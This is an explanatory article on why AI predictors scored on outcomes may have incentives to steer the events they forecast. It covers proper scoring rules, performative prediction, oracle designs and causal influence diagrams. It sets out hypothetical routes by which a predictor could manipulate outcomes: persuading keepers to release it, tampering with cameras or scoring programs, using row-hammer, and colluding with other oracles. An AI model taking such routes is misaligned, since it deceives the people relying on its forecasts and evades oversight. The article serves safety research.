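# Incentives of outcome-scored predictors to manipulate the events they forecast

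## How predictors are scored and why steering can pay

An outcome-scored predictor is a person or system that states how likely an event is and earns a reward that depends on what then happens. Weather forecasters, contestants in online forecasting tournaments and some AI systems in training are scored this way. A proposed kind of AI called an *oracle* would do little besides predict, because its makers would restrict it to answering questions, with no other intended means of acting.

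A predictor can improve its score by learning more about the world or, if it has some influence over the event, by making the event easier to predict. *Steering* means changing the event, or the official record of it, so that the forecast scores better. For example, a sales manager steers by forecasting exactly forty contracts for the quarter and then delaying the forty-first until the next quarter. Steering worries AI safety researchers because people ask for forecasts to learn about the world, and a capable predictor that steers would give them an accurate forecast of a world it had changed to improve its score.

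### The Brier loss

The usual score for yes-or-no events comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "playing the system". He said they found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, so they wrote down something other than what they expected. He wrote that a scoring scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult and perhaps impossible in general, but that it could work in one case, when forecasts are stated as probabilities.

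The Brier loss is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain has a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his published figures are double these and run from 0 to 2.) Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the public tournament Good Judgment Open uses this score. Its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

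The score also depends on *resolution*, the official determination of the value of y. (Meteorologists use the same word for a component of forecast skill.) *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design in which an automatic system looks up the answer in a source chosen beforehand, records a value and computes the reward from that value. A predictor that could get a false value into the source would therefore not need to influence the event itself.

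### What an honest forecast costs

Suppose the event has probability q and the predictor reports p. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². A little algebra turns the average into two terms:

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is a penalty for reporting anything other than q. It is zero only when p = q, so the predictor does best by reporting q. A *proper scoring rule* is any score under which a predictor does best in expectation by reporting its true belief, provided the report does not affect the event. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly* proper if the true belief is the only report that does best, and the Brier loss is strictly proper.

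The second term, q(1 − q), remains however honest the predictor is. It is 0.25 at q = 0.5, 0.0475 at q = 0.95, and zero for a certain event. An honest forecaster therefore scores worse on coin flips than on sunrises.

Brier's own data show how a forecaster normally gets below that floor. It rained on three of the ten days in his table. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best to forecast 0.3 every time, for a loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The actual forecasts had an average loss of 0.095. The forecasters couldn't affect the weather, so the gain came from telling the wet days from the dry ones.

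Now suppose a predictor can influence the hundred events it forecasts, each of which has a probability of one half given its evidence. It could gather more evidence until it can forecast half of them at 95 percent and the other half at 5 percent. Or it could gather no more evidence and use its influence to raise the probability of all hundred to 95 percent. Either strategy reduces its expected loss per event from 0.25 to 0.0475.

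Forecast evaluators have a tool that looks as if it should separate these cases. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to split an average score into miscalibration (how far the stated probabilities miss the observed frequencies), discrimination (how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones) and uncertainty (how hard the events were to begin with). The loss is the first minus the second plus the third. For the hundred events the split gives the following, in expectation:

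| What the predictor does | Chances of the events | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learns more | half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Steers every event towards "yes" | all 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Steers half towards "yes", half towards "no" | half 0.95, half 0.05 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

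An observer could detect the manipulation in the third row, because the events themselves have become easier to predict. The fourth row matches honest learning in every column. If a predictor pushed each event in whichever direction took less effort, nobody could distinguish its scores from those of a very well-informed forecaster.

Gneiting and Raftery warn of a milder form of this confusion. When two forecasters face different sets of events, comparing their scores mixes up how predictable the events were with how good the forecasters are. Atmospheric scientists correct for this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, usually the historical frequency. This helps when the difference in predictability comes from geography or season, but it doesn't correct for steering. If the historical reference is 0.5, its loss is 0.25 whatever happens. The steering predictor's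 loss is 0.0475, which gives it a skill score of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the same score it would have earned through real knowledge.

### Other scoring rules

Choosing a different strictly proper rule does not remove this problem. Gneiting and Raftery show that a (well-behaved) rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probabilities, meaning that its graph lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. Such a curve, drawn over probabilities from 0 to 1, is highest at one of its ends. So under every strictly proper rule, every uncertain event has at least one outcome that would raise the predictor's expected score if the predictor made it certain.

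Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes a stronger claim, that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. This is right for rules that treat "yes" and "no" alike, as the Brier and logarithmic rules do, but lopsided rules behave differently. Suppose the predictor's loss is the Brier loss plus an extra 1 whenever the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel count this rule as equivalent to the Brier rule, because the added term depends only on the outcome and so doesn't affect which report is best. The best report is still q, but the honest expected loss is now q(1 − q) + q, which rises steadily from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. A predictor with influence would now do best to prevent the event, even if it was already 95 percent likely. Two rules that are interchangeable for eliciting honest beliefs can therefore give a predictor opposite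 interests in what happens. With a single predictor, a designer who uses only strictly proper rules can change which outcome the predictor favors but can't remove its interest in the outcome.

### Why properness gives no protection

Proper scoring rules are designed to stop forecasters from gaming the score, but they don't stop forecasters from steering the event. Properness is defined by comparing different reports against one fixed probability q, which assumes the predictor cannot influence q.

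The scoring rule remains proper even if the predictor steers by some means other than its report, such as a phone call or a trade, because the definition of properness doesn't address which q the predictor would prefer. If a call moves the chance from 0.5 to 0.95, the predictor honestly reports 0.95, and the rule rewards both the honest report and the call.

If the report itself affects the event, the proof fails. It compares two reports against the same q, but each report the predictor could make now comes with its own q. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that forecasts don't affect events. They find that the best-scoring report then generally differs from what the predictor believes will happen once it has made that report, so properness no longer guarantees honesty.

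### Incentive, ability and tendency

This does not mean that any given predictor steers. For that, three things would have to be true, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The reward creates an *incentive* to manipulate an event if the predictor would raise its score by changing that event, which can often be worked out with pen and paper. The predictor has the *ability* if it has the access and skill to change the event or its record. It has the *tendency* if training has led it to choose forecasts or actions for their effect on the outcome. Brier's forecasters would have gained from steering the rain but had no means to do it. A stockbroker who publishes price forecasts may have both the incentive and the means, and still never act on them.

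Authors in this field often assume one of the three in order to study another. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume ability by treating the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent and supposing that at least one of its possible answers would lead its keepers to release it. They reason that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. This is a reasonable way to test a design, but it doesn't show whether an existing system could persuade anyone to do anything.

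Tendency is the hardest to establish. Developers train most AI systems by gradient descent: they adjust the system's internal parameters step by step in whatever direction lowers the loss on the training examples. Ordinarily that calculation treats the outcome as given and takes no account of any effect the forecast had on it. Hudson asks how steering could arise in such a system and suggests four routes:

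- The system might carry out a search of its own, comparing candidate forecasts by the score each would bring.
- Selection might come from outside gradient descent, for instance when developers train a population of models and keep the high scorers, or when competing firms do the same through the market.
- A system trained only on past events might carry what it learned over into a setting where it knows that its forecasts have effects, and start to use them.
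- Developers might at some point build powerful systems by a method other than gradient-based updates.

These are hypotheses about mechanisms. Hudson offers them as ways it could happen, and each needs its own evidence.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A predictor can also influence an event without steering it. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. If readers respond as they assume, any of three forecasts (10, 60 or 90 percent) would prove correct once published.

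Suppose the predictor publishes 60 percent because its estimate happened to settle there after it allowed for the readers' reaction. The forecast affects the bank and is self-fulfilling, but this isn't steering, because neither training nor deliberation selected 60 percent for its effect on the score. In fact, 60 percent scores worst of the three forecasts, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24 against 0.09 for 10 or 90 percent. If training, or the predictor's own deliberation, moves it off 60 percent *because* 10 and 90 score better, that is steering. A predictor could publish 90 percent, and a run could follow, with or without steering. The difference is whether the predictor would have settled on that number if its effect on the score had played no part in the choice.

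The two better forecasts also have the same Brier loss, so the predictor scores equally well whether the bank almost certainly survives or almost certainly faces a run.

### From oracles to forecasting systems

This concern predates any AI system capable of such manipulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined such a system as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and examined ways to control it. At the time, they and others mostly feared that an oracle would escape. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, focuses on social engineering, where the oracle might persuade, bribe or trick its keepers into giving it more power. It considers limiting the oracle's vocabulary to "yes", "no" and "undetermined",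 but concedes that even this would not prevent manipulation through the content of the answers.

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke linked the worry about manipulation to scoring. They proposed rewarding the oracle with a proper scoring rule only when nobody reads its answer. Three years later, Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, a general theory in machine learning of predictions that change what they predict. Oesterheld and colleagues then combined the two lines of work, asking which scoring rules would keep an oracle honest when its forecasts have effects. Hudson, who follows them, repeats a bleaker version of the argument, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." Hudson's own examples of performative prediction are more ordinary, such as inflation forecasts that change what consumers do and crime forecasts that change where police go.

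That last remark depends on enormous ability and a settled tendency, and the arithmetic of q(1 − q) establishes neither. The scoring itself, however, has become common. Developers train large language models to predict text using a loss that, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed. Most of that training uses existing text, which no prediction can change. Developers now also train language models to forecast real-world events, some of which are still undecided when the model gives its forecast.

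## Routes from a forecast to the event it forecasts

A forecast can change the event it forecasts only through a chain of causes that begins with the answer or with the work of producing it. Most writing on these chains consists of stories and small models, which can show that a chain is possible but not how often a real predictor would use it.

### The parable of Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by Abram Demski, describes a forecasting machine whose makers want it to be as accurate as possible, but which ends up interfering with the world in ways they never intended. One worry in the story is that when the machine announces that stocks will rise, people buy, and their buying pushes prices up. A machine rewarded for accuracy could therefore come to favor self-fulfilling forecasts.

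An engineer in the story replies that, to favor such forecasts on purpose, the machine would have to estimate how likely an event is if it forecasts that event. But the machine has no forecast separate from what it expects to observe, so it would be estimating the probability of the event given the event, which is always one. This argument may hold for a machine that cannot represent its own forecast as something that happens in the world. It doesn't cover what happens after a forecast is published, when people react and the results become training data for the machine.

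Demski raises three other concerns. Several different forecasts might each come true if announced, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. The predictor might also make people's behavior more regular, and so easier to forecast. And where people can profit from forecasts, they can profit from causing disruptions that nobody else expects. For example, a chief executive could bet against her own company's shares and then deliberately ruin the company.

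Byrnes (*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, 2021) cites the story for a narrower claim, that a system trained on real predictions can, in some circumstances, learn to manipulate the world as well as understand it. Learning to manipulate requires *live scoring*, where the outcome is still open when the system gives its forecast. Under *offline scoring*, the outcome is already fixed, as when the language model GPT-3 learned to predict existing text.

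### An oracle with one way out

Armstrong and O'Rourke test their oracle designs in a model with a single decision. Someone asks a question, and the oracle picks one output from a list o₁, o₂, … oₙ, e. Every output except e simply ends the episode. Output e leads to the oracle's release by a path that the model leaves out. Release earns the highest reward available, so an oracle that maximizes reward picks e.

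Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic assumption, that e exists and the oracle can find it, already contains nearly all of the conclusion, so the conclusion follows immediately. Their only evidence that e might exist comes from informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor. The "oracle" persuaded the supervisor to let it out surprisingly often.

The model is more useful for comparing designs. A designer can make e worthless or remove it from the list, and either change works whatever e turns out to be. But the model includes only one route, from the answer to the keeper, and a predictor could affect an event in several other ways.

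### A decision-maker reads the answer

Byrnes describes a learning system that receives a stock's price and related news and constantly updates its prediction of the next price. Traders secretly watch those predictions. When the system keeps predicting a rise that doesn't come, they decide the stock is cheap and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falls. Over many stocks, the system's predicted falls often turn out wrong and its predicted rises seldom do, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

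Nobody in this example designed or wanted the distortion, and the system never issued a forecast. Every catastrophe of this kind that Byrnes could think of sounded far-fetched, but he still thought the drift was probably dangerous. He suggests three remedies. The traders could permanently switch off learning before they look inside the system. They could look, but keep the effects of anything they do out of its future data. Or they could tell the system what they saw and did, so that it learns that the price rose because people read its expectations and bought. The third remedy corrects the system's mistake but also gives it the knowledge a predictor would need to move prices deliberately.

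If people must act on an oracle's answer, the designer can restrict which answers it can give. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list of permitted answers, each too short to contain a persuasive argument. This does much less to prevent self-fulfilling answers, since a bare "yes" could be enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limitation and recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave no answer. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

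Some questions can be redesigned to remove an incentive for manipulation. Suppose a funder asks an oracle which research project will do best, then funds the one it names. That project may succeed merely because it got the money. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version in which the funder also funds a second project, chosen at random, and rewards the oracle only if the oracle's choice does better. Because both projects get money, the oracle gains nothing just from directing funds to one of them.

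### The public reads the answer

Publishing a forecast can make it more likely to come true, as with the bank run, or less likely. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a forecast that makes itself less likely a *self-refuting prophecy*. An example is "You aren't going to think about ice cream."

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a numerical example of a self-fulfilling forecast. A company would earn b if nobody published a forecast. If the oracle announces a profit of x, investors and customers react, and the company earns 0.7b + 0.6x. Take b = 6. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 7.8, and the squared error is 1.8² = 3.24. To be right, the oracle must announce a number that equals its own result:

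x = 0.7b + 0.6x, so x = 1.75b = 10.5

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it remains correct after people have reacted to it. This forecast has zero error and makes the company 75 percent more profitable than it would have been without a forecast.

A forecaster could arrive at 10.5 by solving the equation or by announcing, each time, whatever the company earned last time. Starting from 6, the second method gives 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, and so on towards 10.5. It works even if the forecaster doesn't know that publishing the forecast affects earnings.

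The simplest way to stop a forecast from influencing the event through its readers is to seal it until the outcome is known, but then people can't use it beforehand. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose scoring the forecast only on randomly chosen occasions, called *erasure events*, when nobody sees it.

### Searches and messages along the way

A predictor can also affect the world while still preparing a forecast. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, considers a system that fills in blanks in text. Its users ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___", and then give it journal articles about whatever material it named. Suppose articles on pyrite tend to be nonsense and articles on hematite are clear. If the system judges each answer by how well it fits with everything it expects to read next, it may say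 "hematite" because the hematite articles would be easier to predict.

A reader pointed out that this would be a mistake in reasoning. If naming pyrite causes articles on pyrite to follow, the system should predict strange articles after "pyrite", and has no reason to assign "pyrite" itself a lower probability. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb might still make the mistake, as people do when they reject a claim because they dislike its consequences. By 2021 he regarded it as one of many reasoning errors that further training would probably correct.

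Predictors with web access and email have far more influence over what they read next, because their messages reach people. Suppose a system must forecast whether a company will deny a takeover rumor by Friday. It emails the press office to ask, and the press office, now aware of the rumor, issues a denial. The email changed the outcome even if the system sent it only to gather information.

The most direct measure is to give the system a saved copy of the web and no means of sending anything. Read-only access to the live web is weaker, because the people who run a site can see what visitors look up. For the solar cell system, Byrnes proposes fixing the reading list before training starts, or restoring the network to its earlier state after each answer and before the reading that follows from it. He expects such measures to be messier than they sound, but thinks at least one would work.

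### Side effects of the computation

Computers affect their surroundings just by running. Byrnes imagines a system whose memory chips emit radio signals whenever it thinks about a certain type of zebra, and whose inputs eventually change as a result. Row-hammer is a real example, in which a program that reads one row of a memory chip rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in neighboring rows. A system that happened to produce a suitable pattern of reads might alter the stored answer against which its guess will be scored. Offline scoring therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because the outcome may already be settled in the world while its record is stored in the same computer as the predictor.

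Byrnes's most thorough safeguard is to train the system in an underground bunker under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. He also argues that training by trial and error would keep and refine an accidental success with row-hammer, while ordinary gradient calculations would be as likely to drop it as to keep it. In 2019 he thought that stopping a system from finding such effects by chance was a manageable cybersecurity problem. He was much less hopeful about a system that works out from general knowledge that it is an AI running on a computer, and then reasons about what that computer might be able to do.

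### The instrument that records the outcome

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) takes an example from earlier work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals a diamond from the vault and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in its place. The model had predicted that image, so its forecast scores perfectly even though the diamond is gone.

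In that case the thief tampered with the camera, but a predictor could also gain from doing so, because a camera pointed at a fixed picture is easier to predict than one pointed at a vault. Someone betting on tomorrow's temperature might likewise find it easier to warm the thermometer than to study the weather. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a good predictor must model the camera as well as the world, because almost anything in the world might affect the camera. A predictor would thus learn a good deal about how to tamper with its instruments by becoming more accurate.

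A predictor could also manipulate the program that scores it. One entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed that an oracle predict the best future posts on a research forum, with a machine-learning model scoring the prediction by its similarity to the real posts. The entrant warned that the oracle might write text that attacked the scoring model, and suggested a simpler measure of similarity as a fallback. Hiding the answer from people does not prevent such an attack, because the scoring program still reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design therefore requires an automatic scoring system that cannot be manipulated. Using several independent instruments, all chosen in advance, would make this requirement easier to meet.

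### Other predictors

A second predictor can reopen a route that the designer closed for the first. Suppose an erasure event hides an oracle's answer, and the user then asks another oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicts this, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to ask again after an erasure.

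Two restricted oracles could also collude. Suppose a designer trusts any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designer could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but the combined message may be harmful even if each half is harmless. To prevent this, the designer has to score and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. A single oracle poses the same problem if its reward covers several questions, because it could then give an early answer that makes a later question easier.

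Predictors can also influence each other through what they believe about prediction. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019) argues that belief in "superpredictors" could lead a system to make self-fulfilling prophecies even if it has only a rough, outsider's picture of itself. In a thought experiment from the debate over Demski's story, a predictor doesn't realize that it is the box on its user's desk. It believes, wrongly at first, that this box always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a century, which depends on how much effort she puts into protecting them after hearing the forecast. A pessimistic forecast would make her buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the predictor works out the lowest probability that would prove self-fulfilling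 and reports it. This makes its belief about the box true, and the score won't correct the belief because the forecast was accurate.

Byrnes suggests asking about a world without advanced AI, for example how people there would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's. This excludes other predictors from the scenario. But nobody can observe that world, so nobody can score the answer against it.

### Which routes need a plan

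An oracle would almost certainly need a plan to talk its keeper into releasing it. It would have to find the right message among an enormous number, and a failed attempt may earn no reward for training to reinforce. Two colluding oracles face the same difficulty, because neither half of a dangerous message achieves anything alone. A text-only predictor that needed a screen in front of a camera would have to get someone to put it there.

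The distortions in the stock and company examples need only a correlation between the system's forecasts and what then happens. A small model from the same debate illustrates this. In each round, a predictor announces A or B. If it announces B, B happens. If it announces A, A happens 99 percent of the time and B happens otherwise. The predictor assumes that A has a fixed chance unrelated to its announcements, estimates that chance from the record, and announces A that often. But if it announces A in a fraction p of rounds, A happens in only 0.99p of them, so the estimate keeps falling. It can settle only at zero, where the predictor always announces B and is always right.

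The drift in this model is extremely slow. The predictor averages over its whole history, so after n rounds its estimate has shrunk on average roughly in proportion to n^(−0.01), and the record must become about 10³⁰ times longer before the estimate halves. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few rounds would affect the estimate far more than the drift. How fast a correlation distorts forecasts depends on how strongly people react, and Byrnes's traders react much more strongly than people do in this model.

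Drift of this kind isn't steering, because nothing selects the forecasts for their effect on the score. But steering can also happen without a plan. If a system is trained by trial and error and its emails to press offices happen to precede good scores, it will send more of them, whether or not it represents why they work. Training could reinforce row-hammer in the same way after one accidental success.

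### Why a predictor would look for these routes

Hubinger and colleagues assume something close to the common objection that a system trained only to predict has no reason to manipulate events. They assume that a predictive model is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never gives a worse answer now to make later ones easier. Such a model wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, they write, unless it was predicting an agent that would. The assumption excludes long-term schemes, but a myopic predictor could still give a self-fulfilling answer to the current question, since that may be the most accurate answer available. Hubinger and colleagues also think myopia has to be established. If all we know about a model is that its developers trained it to predict, they say, we can't safely use it for anything, because it might do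 anything in unfamiliar situations.

A reader of Byrnes's 2019 post made the objection in more detail. Byrnes had imagined a system completing a sentence about a new EU law with a plea for help from inside a computer chip, begging someone to feed it only zeros. If the plea worked, the zeros would be very easy to predict. The reader replied that the plea is a terrible guess at how the sentence continues. Training would make it less likely every time and would not reward the easy predictions afterwards.

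Byrnes accepted that training wouldn't reward the plea. He thought it could still emerge from habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns in all available information (including information about the system's own processing) and choosing the next word by how plausible the whole continuation seems. Another participant in the discussion agreed that a system might look ahead in this way, but still doubted that training would encourage strategic behavior.

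Two years later Byrnes had moved closer to the objectors. He argued, as a low-confidence hunch, that when the outcomes are already fixed, nothing in training pushes a system to consider how its computation affects the outside world. A commenter answered that training might produce a system that plans in the real world because such a system is simpler, even if planning never improved its score. Byrnes thought a system unable to plan would be simpler and would predict just as well. They disagreed, without evidence to settle the question, about whether planning is an extra ability or follows from the abilities that prediction already requires, such as modeling the world and searching through strategies.

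That dispute is about offline scoring. If developers publish a system's forecasts, wait for the outcomes and train on the results, the forecasts can change the data the system learns from. The developers may believe they are still teaching it to predict when they have started rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts.

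## Formal analysis with causal influence diagrams

A predictor trained on the outcomes of its published forecasts is rewarded for changing those outcomes only if the forecast can affect the event and the event then affects the score. A *causal influence diagram* shows such connections and marks the nodes for a system's decision and its reward. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues use them to identify which parts of the world a system could gain reward by controlling.

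### Nodes, arrows and functions

Suppose a system publishes a forecast every Monday of whether a toy shop will sell out of a certain toy by Friday. It can choose 10, 50 or 90 percent. On Friday its developers check the shelf and compute the Brier loss. The diagram contains three types of node:

- The *decision node* is the forecast.
- The *utility node* is the score, which is minus the Brier loss, so that higher is better.
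- The *structure nodes* are everything else the modeler includes. Here they are the toy's popularity, the online searches for it that the system sees on Monday, and the event (whether the toy sells out).

An arrow stands for causal influence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) says that a chain of arrows should lead from X to Y if and only if someone who changed X from outside could affect Y. Correlation isn't enough. For example, heavy searching on Monday often precedes an empty shelf on Friday because a popular toy causes both, but faking the search figures wouldn't empty the shelf by itself, so there is no direct arrow from searches to the event. Arrows into the decision node show the information available to the system when it decides.

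Shoppers read the forecast before Friday, so the main chain is popularity → searches → forecast → event → score. One more arrow runs from popularity to event, and another runs from forecast to score. The arrows must not form a loop, and they don't, because shoppers react after the forecast and before the count.

The diagram shows which influences exist but not how strong they are. A *structural causal influence model* adds that information by giving every node except the decision a function that sets the node's value from its own random input and the values of the nodes with arrows into it. It also gives the probabilities of the random inputs, which are independent of each other.

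In the toy shop example, one week's popularity and search figures are held fixed, and the event's random input is a ticket numbered from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. A forecast of 90 percent makes shoppers hurry, and the toy sells out if the ticket is 9 or lower. After a forecast of 50 percent, it sells out if the ticket is 5 or lower, and after a forecast of 10 percent, if the ticket is 4 or lower.

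The system's *policy* is the function that sets the decision node's value, choosing a forecast based on what the system sees. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected score, which here means a lower expected loss. The expected loss is 0.33 for a forecast of 10 percent, 0.25 for 50 percent and 0.09 for 90 percent, so the optimal policy publishes 90 percent.

### The instrumental control incentive

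We can use these functions to calculate what would have happened on the same ticket after a different forecast. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use such comparisons to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a system has this incentive over the event if its expected score would change if the forecast stayed the same but the event turned out as it would have after a different forecast.

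In symbols, X_d is the value that a variable X would have taken if the decision had been d. U_{X_d} is the reward when the system keeps its actual decision but X takes the value X_d. This is a *nested counterfactual*, because it puts the result of one hypothetical change into another. Given what the system sees, it has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d makes

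E[U_{X_d} | what the system sees] ≠ E[U | what the system sees]

Suppose the system publishes 90 percent and the ticket is 7. The toy sells out, and the loss is 0.01. With a forecast of 50 percent, the same ticket would have left toys unsold. If we score the 90 percent forecast against that outcome instead, the loss is 0.81. This substitution raises the average loss over all ten tickets from 0.09 to 0.41. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the event.

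The word "instrumental" limits the definition to effects that serve as a means to reward. If the forecast also crowds the bus to the shop, but the crowding doesn't affect sales or anything else that matters to the score, the predictor has no instrumental incentive to crowd the bus, even if every optimal forecast does so.

### Reading the incentive from the drawing

Nobody needs the functions to find out whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward:

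decision → … → X → … → reward

This criterion is *sound*, meaning that without such a chain no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive. If no chain leads from the decision to X, X would have taken the same value after any decision. If no chain leads from X to the reward, changing X does not change the reward. In both cases the nested counterfactual equals the actual reward, so there is no incentive.

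The criterion is also *complete*: if the chain exists, some choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove this by constructing an example in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, one of two preprints combined in *Agent Incentives*. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each node on the chain after the decision copies the node before it, and all nodes off the chain are 0, so the reward equals the decision and the best decision is 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the nodes after it would copy that 0 and the reward would fall to 0.

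If the diagram has no such chain, no system that fits it has the incentive. If there is a chain, at least one system that fits the diagram has the incentive, but others can lack it, so no test that uses the diagram alone could do better.

### One diagram, four shops

The toy shop's diagram contains the chain forecast → event → score, so the predictor can have an incentive to influence the event. The cases in the table below have the same diagram and the same three permitted forecasts, and differ only in how people respond.

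| Response to the forecast | Chance of selling out after 10 / 50 / 90 percent | Best forecast | Expected loss | Loss if the event went as after another forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers hurry | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 90 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 (as after 10), 0.41 (as after 50) |
| Nobody reacts | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 90 percent | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The shop orders a little more stock | 1.0 / 0.9 / 0.8 | 90 percent | 0.17 | 0.01 (as after 10), 0.09 (as after 50) |
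| The shop orders much more stock | 0.9 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The system publishes the same forecast and earns the same score whether shoppers hurry or nobody reacts, but when nobody reacts it has no instrumental control incentive on the event. A more careful modeler would have left out the arrow from forecast to event in that case.

When the shop responds to the forecast by ordering a little more stock, the incentive exists even though the forecast lowers the system's score by making the event less certain. An instrumental control incentive shows that the system would gain from a separate way to influence the shop. For example, it could record 90 percent with the scorers and privately tell the shop 10 percent. The incentive doesn't show that the published forecast steers the event in the system's favor, because the definition counts any difference in expected reward.

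When the shop orders much more stock, the forecast can move the chance of selling out from 0.9 to 0.1, but the system has no instrumental control incentive. A forecast of 50 percent has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the shop sells out, so with that forecast held fixed, the system gains nothing by changing the event. This is a rather narrow kind of safety, because the system would still gain by telling the shop 10 percent and recording 90 percent, for an expected loss of 0.09. The definition does not capture that gain because it changes the event without also changing the recorded forecast.

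In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) accept that a diagram can admit an incentive that the real case lacks. They point to a known result about ordinary causal graphs, that if a graph permits two variables to depend on each other, they do so under almost all choices of probabilities. They think a similar result probably holds for incentives. If so, an incentive that the diagram admits would rarely be completely absent, but it could still be very small. The diagram for a shop where one customer in a million reads the forecast is the same as for a shop where every customer does.

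### Value of control

The older idea of *value of control* leaves out the question of whether the system can affect the variable. A variable X has positive value of control if the system could expect a higher reward when it also got to choose how X behaves. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues cite a description of it as the most a decision-maker should pay a wizard to control X for them. Formally,

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

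where π is the system's policy and g is any new function for X that uses the same inputs as the old one.

Value of control is a poor guide to behavior because it depends on the reward and ignores whether the agent can influence the variable. Carey and colleagues note that a chess program would always value its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. The 2019 preprint had counted every such case as an incentive. To correct this, they introduced the instrumental control incentive, which also requires the agent to have at least some ability to influence the variable.

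The graphical criterion for value of control is a chain of arrows from X to the reward that remains after the modeler deletes any arrows into the decision that carry no useful information. The chain may pass through the decision itself, as searches → forecast → score does in the toy example. A forecaster could therefore benefit from control over the search figures, by making them more informative, or over the event, by making it more predictable. But the system sees the searches before it decides, so its forecast cannot change them, and it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

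Everitt, Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference between value of control and an instrumental control incentive with a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The user's opinions before seeing any posts have positive value of control, but the system can't change them. It has an instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions, because the posts affect those opinions, which in turn affect clicks. For example, emotional users might be easier to predict, so the system could earn more clicks by first showing posts that stir people up.

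### Three arrangements for a forecaster

When a system forecasts events that have already happened, the diagram has arrows from the forecast and the event to the score, but none from the forecast to the event. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the event, although the event still has positive value of control. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues use this diagram for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). They add that once in use, such a system keeps acting as if its answers don't affect the events, even where they do.

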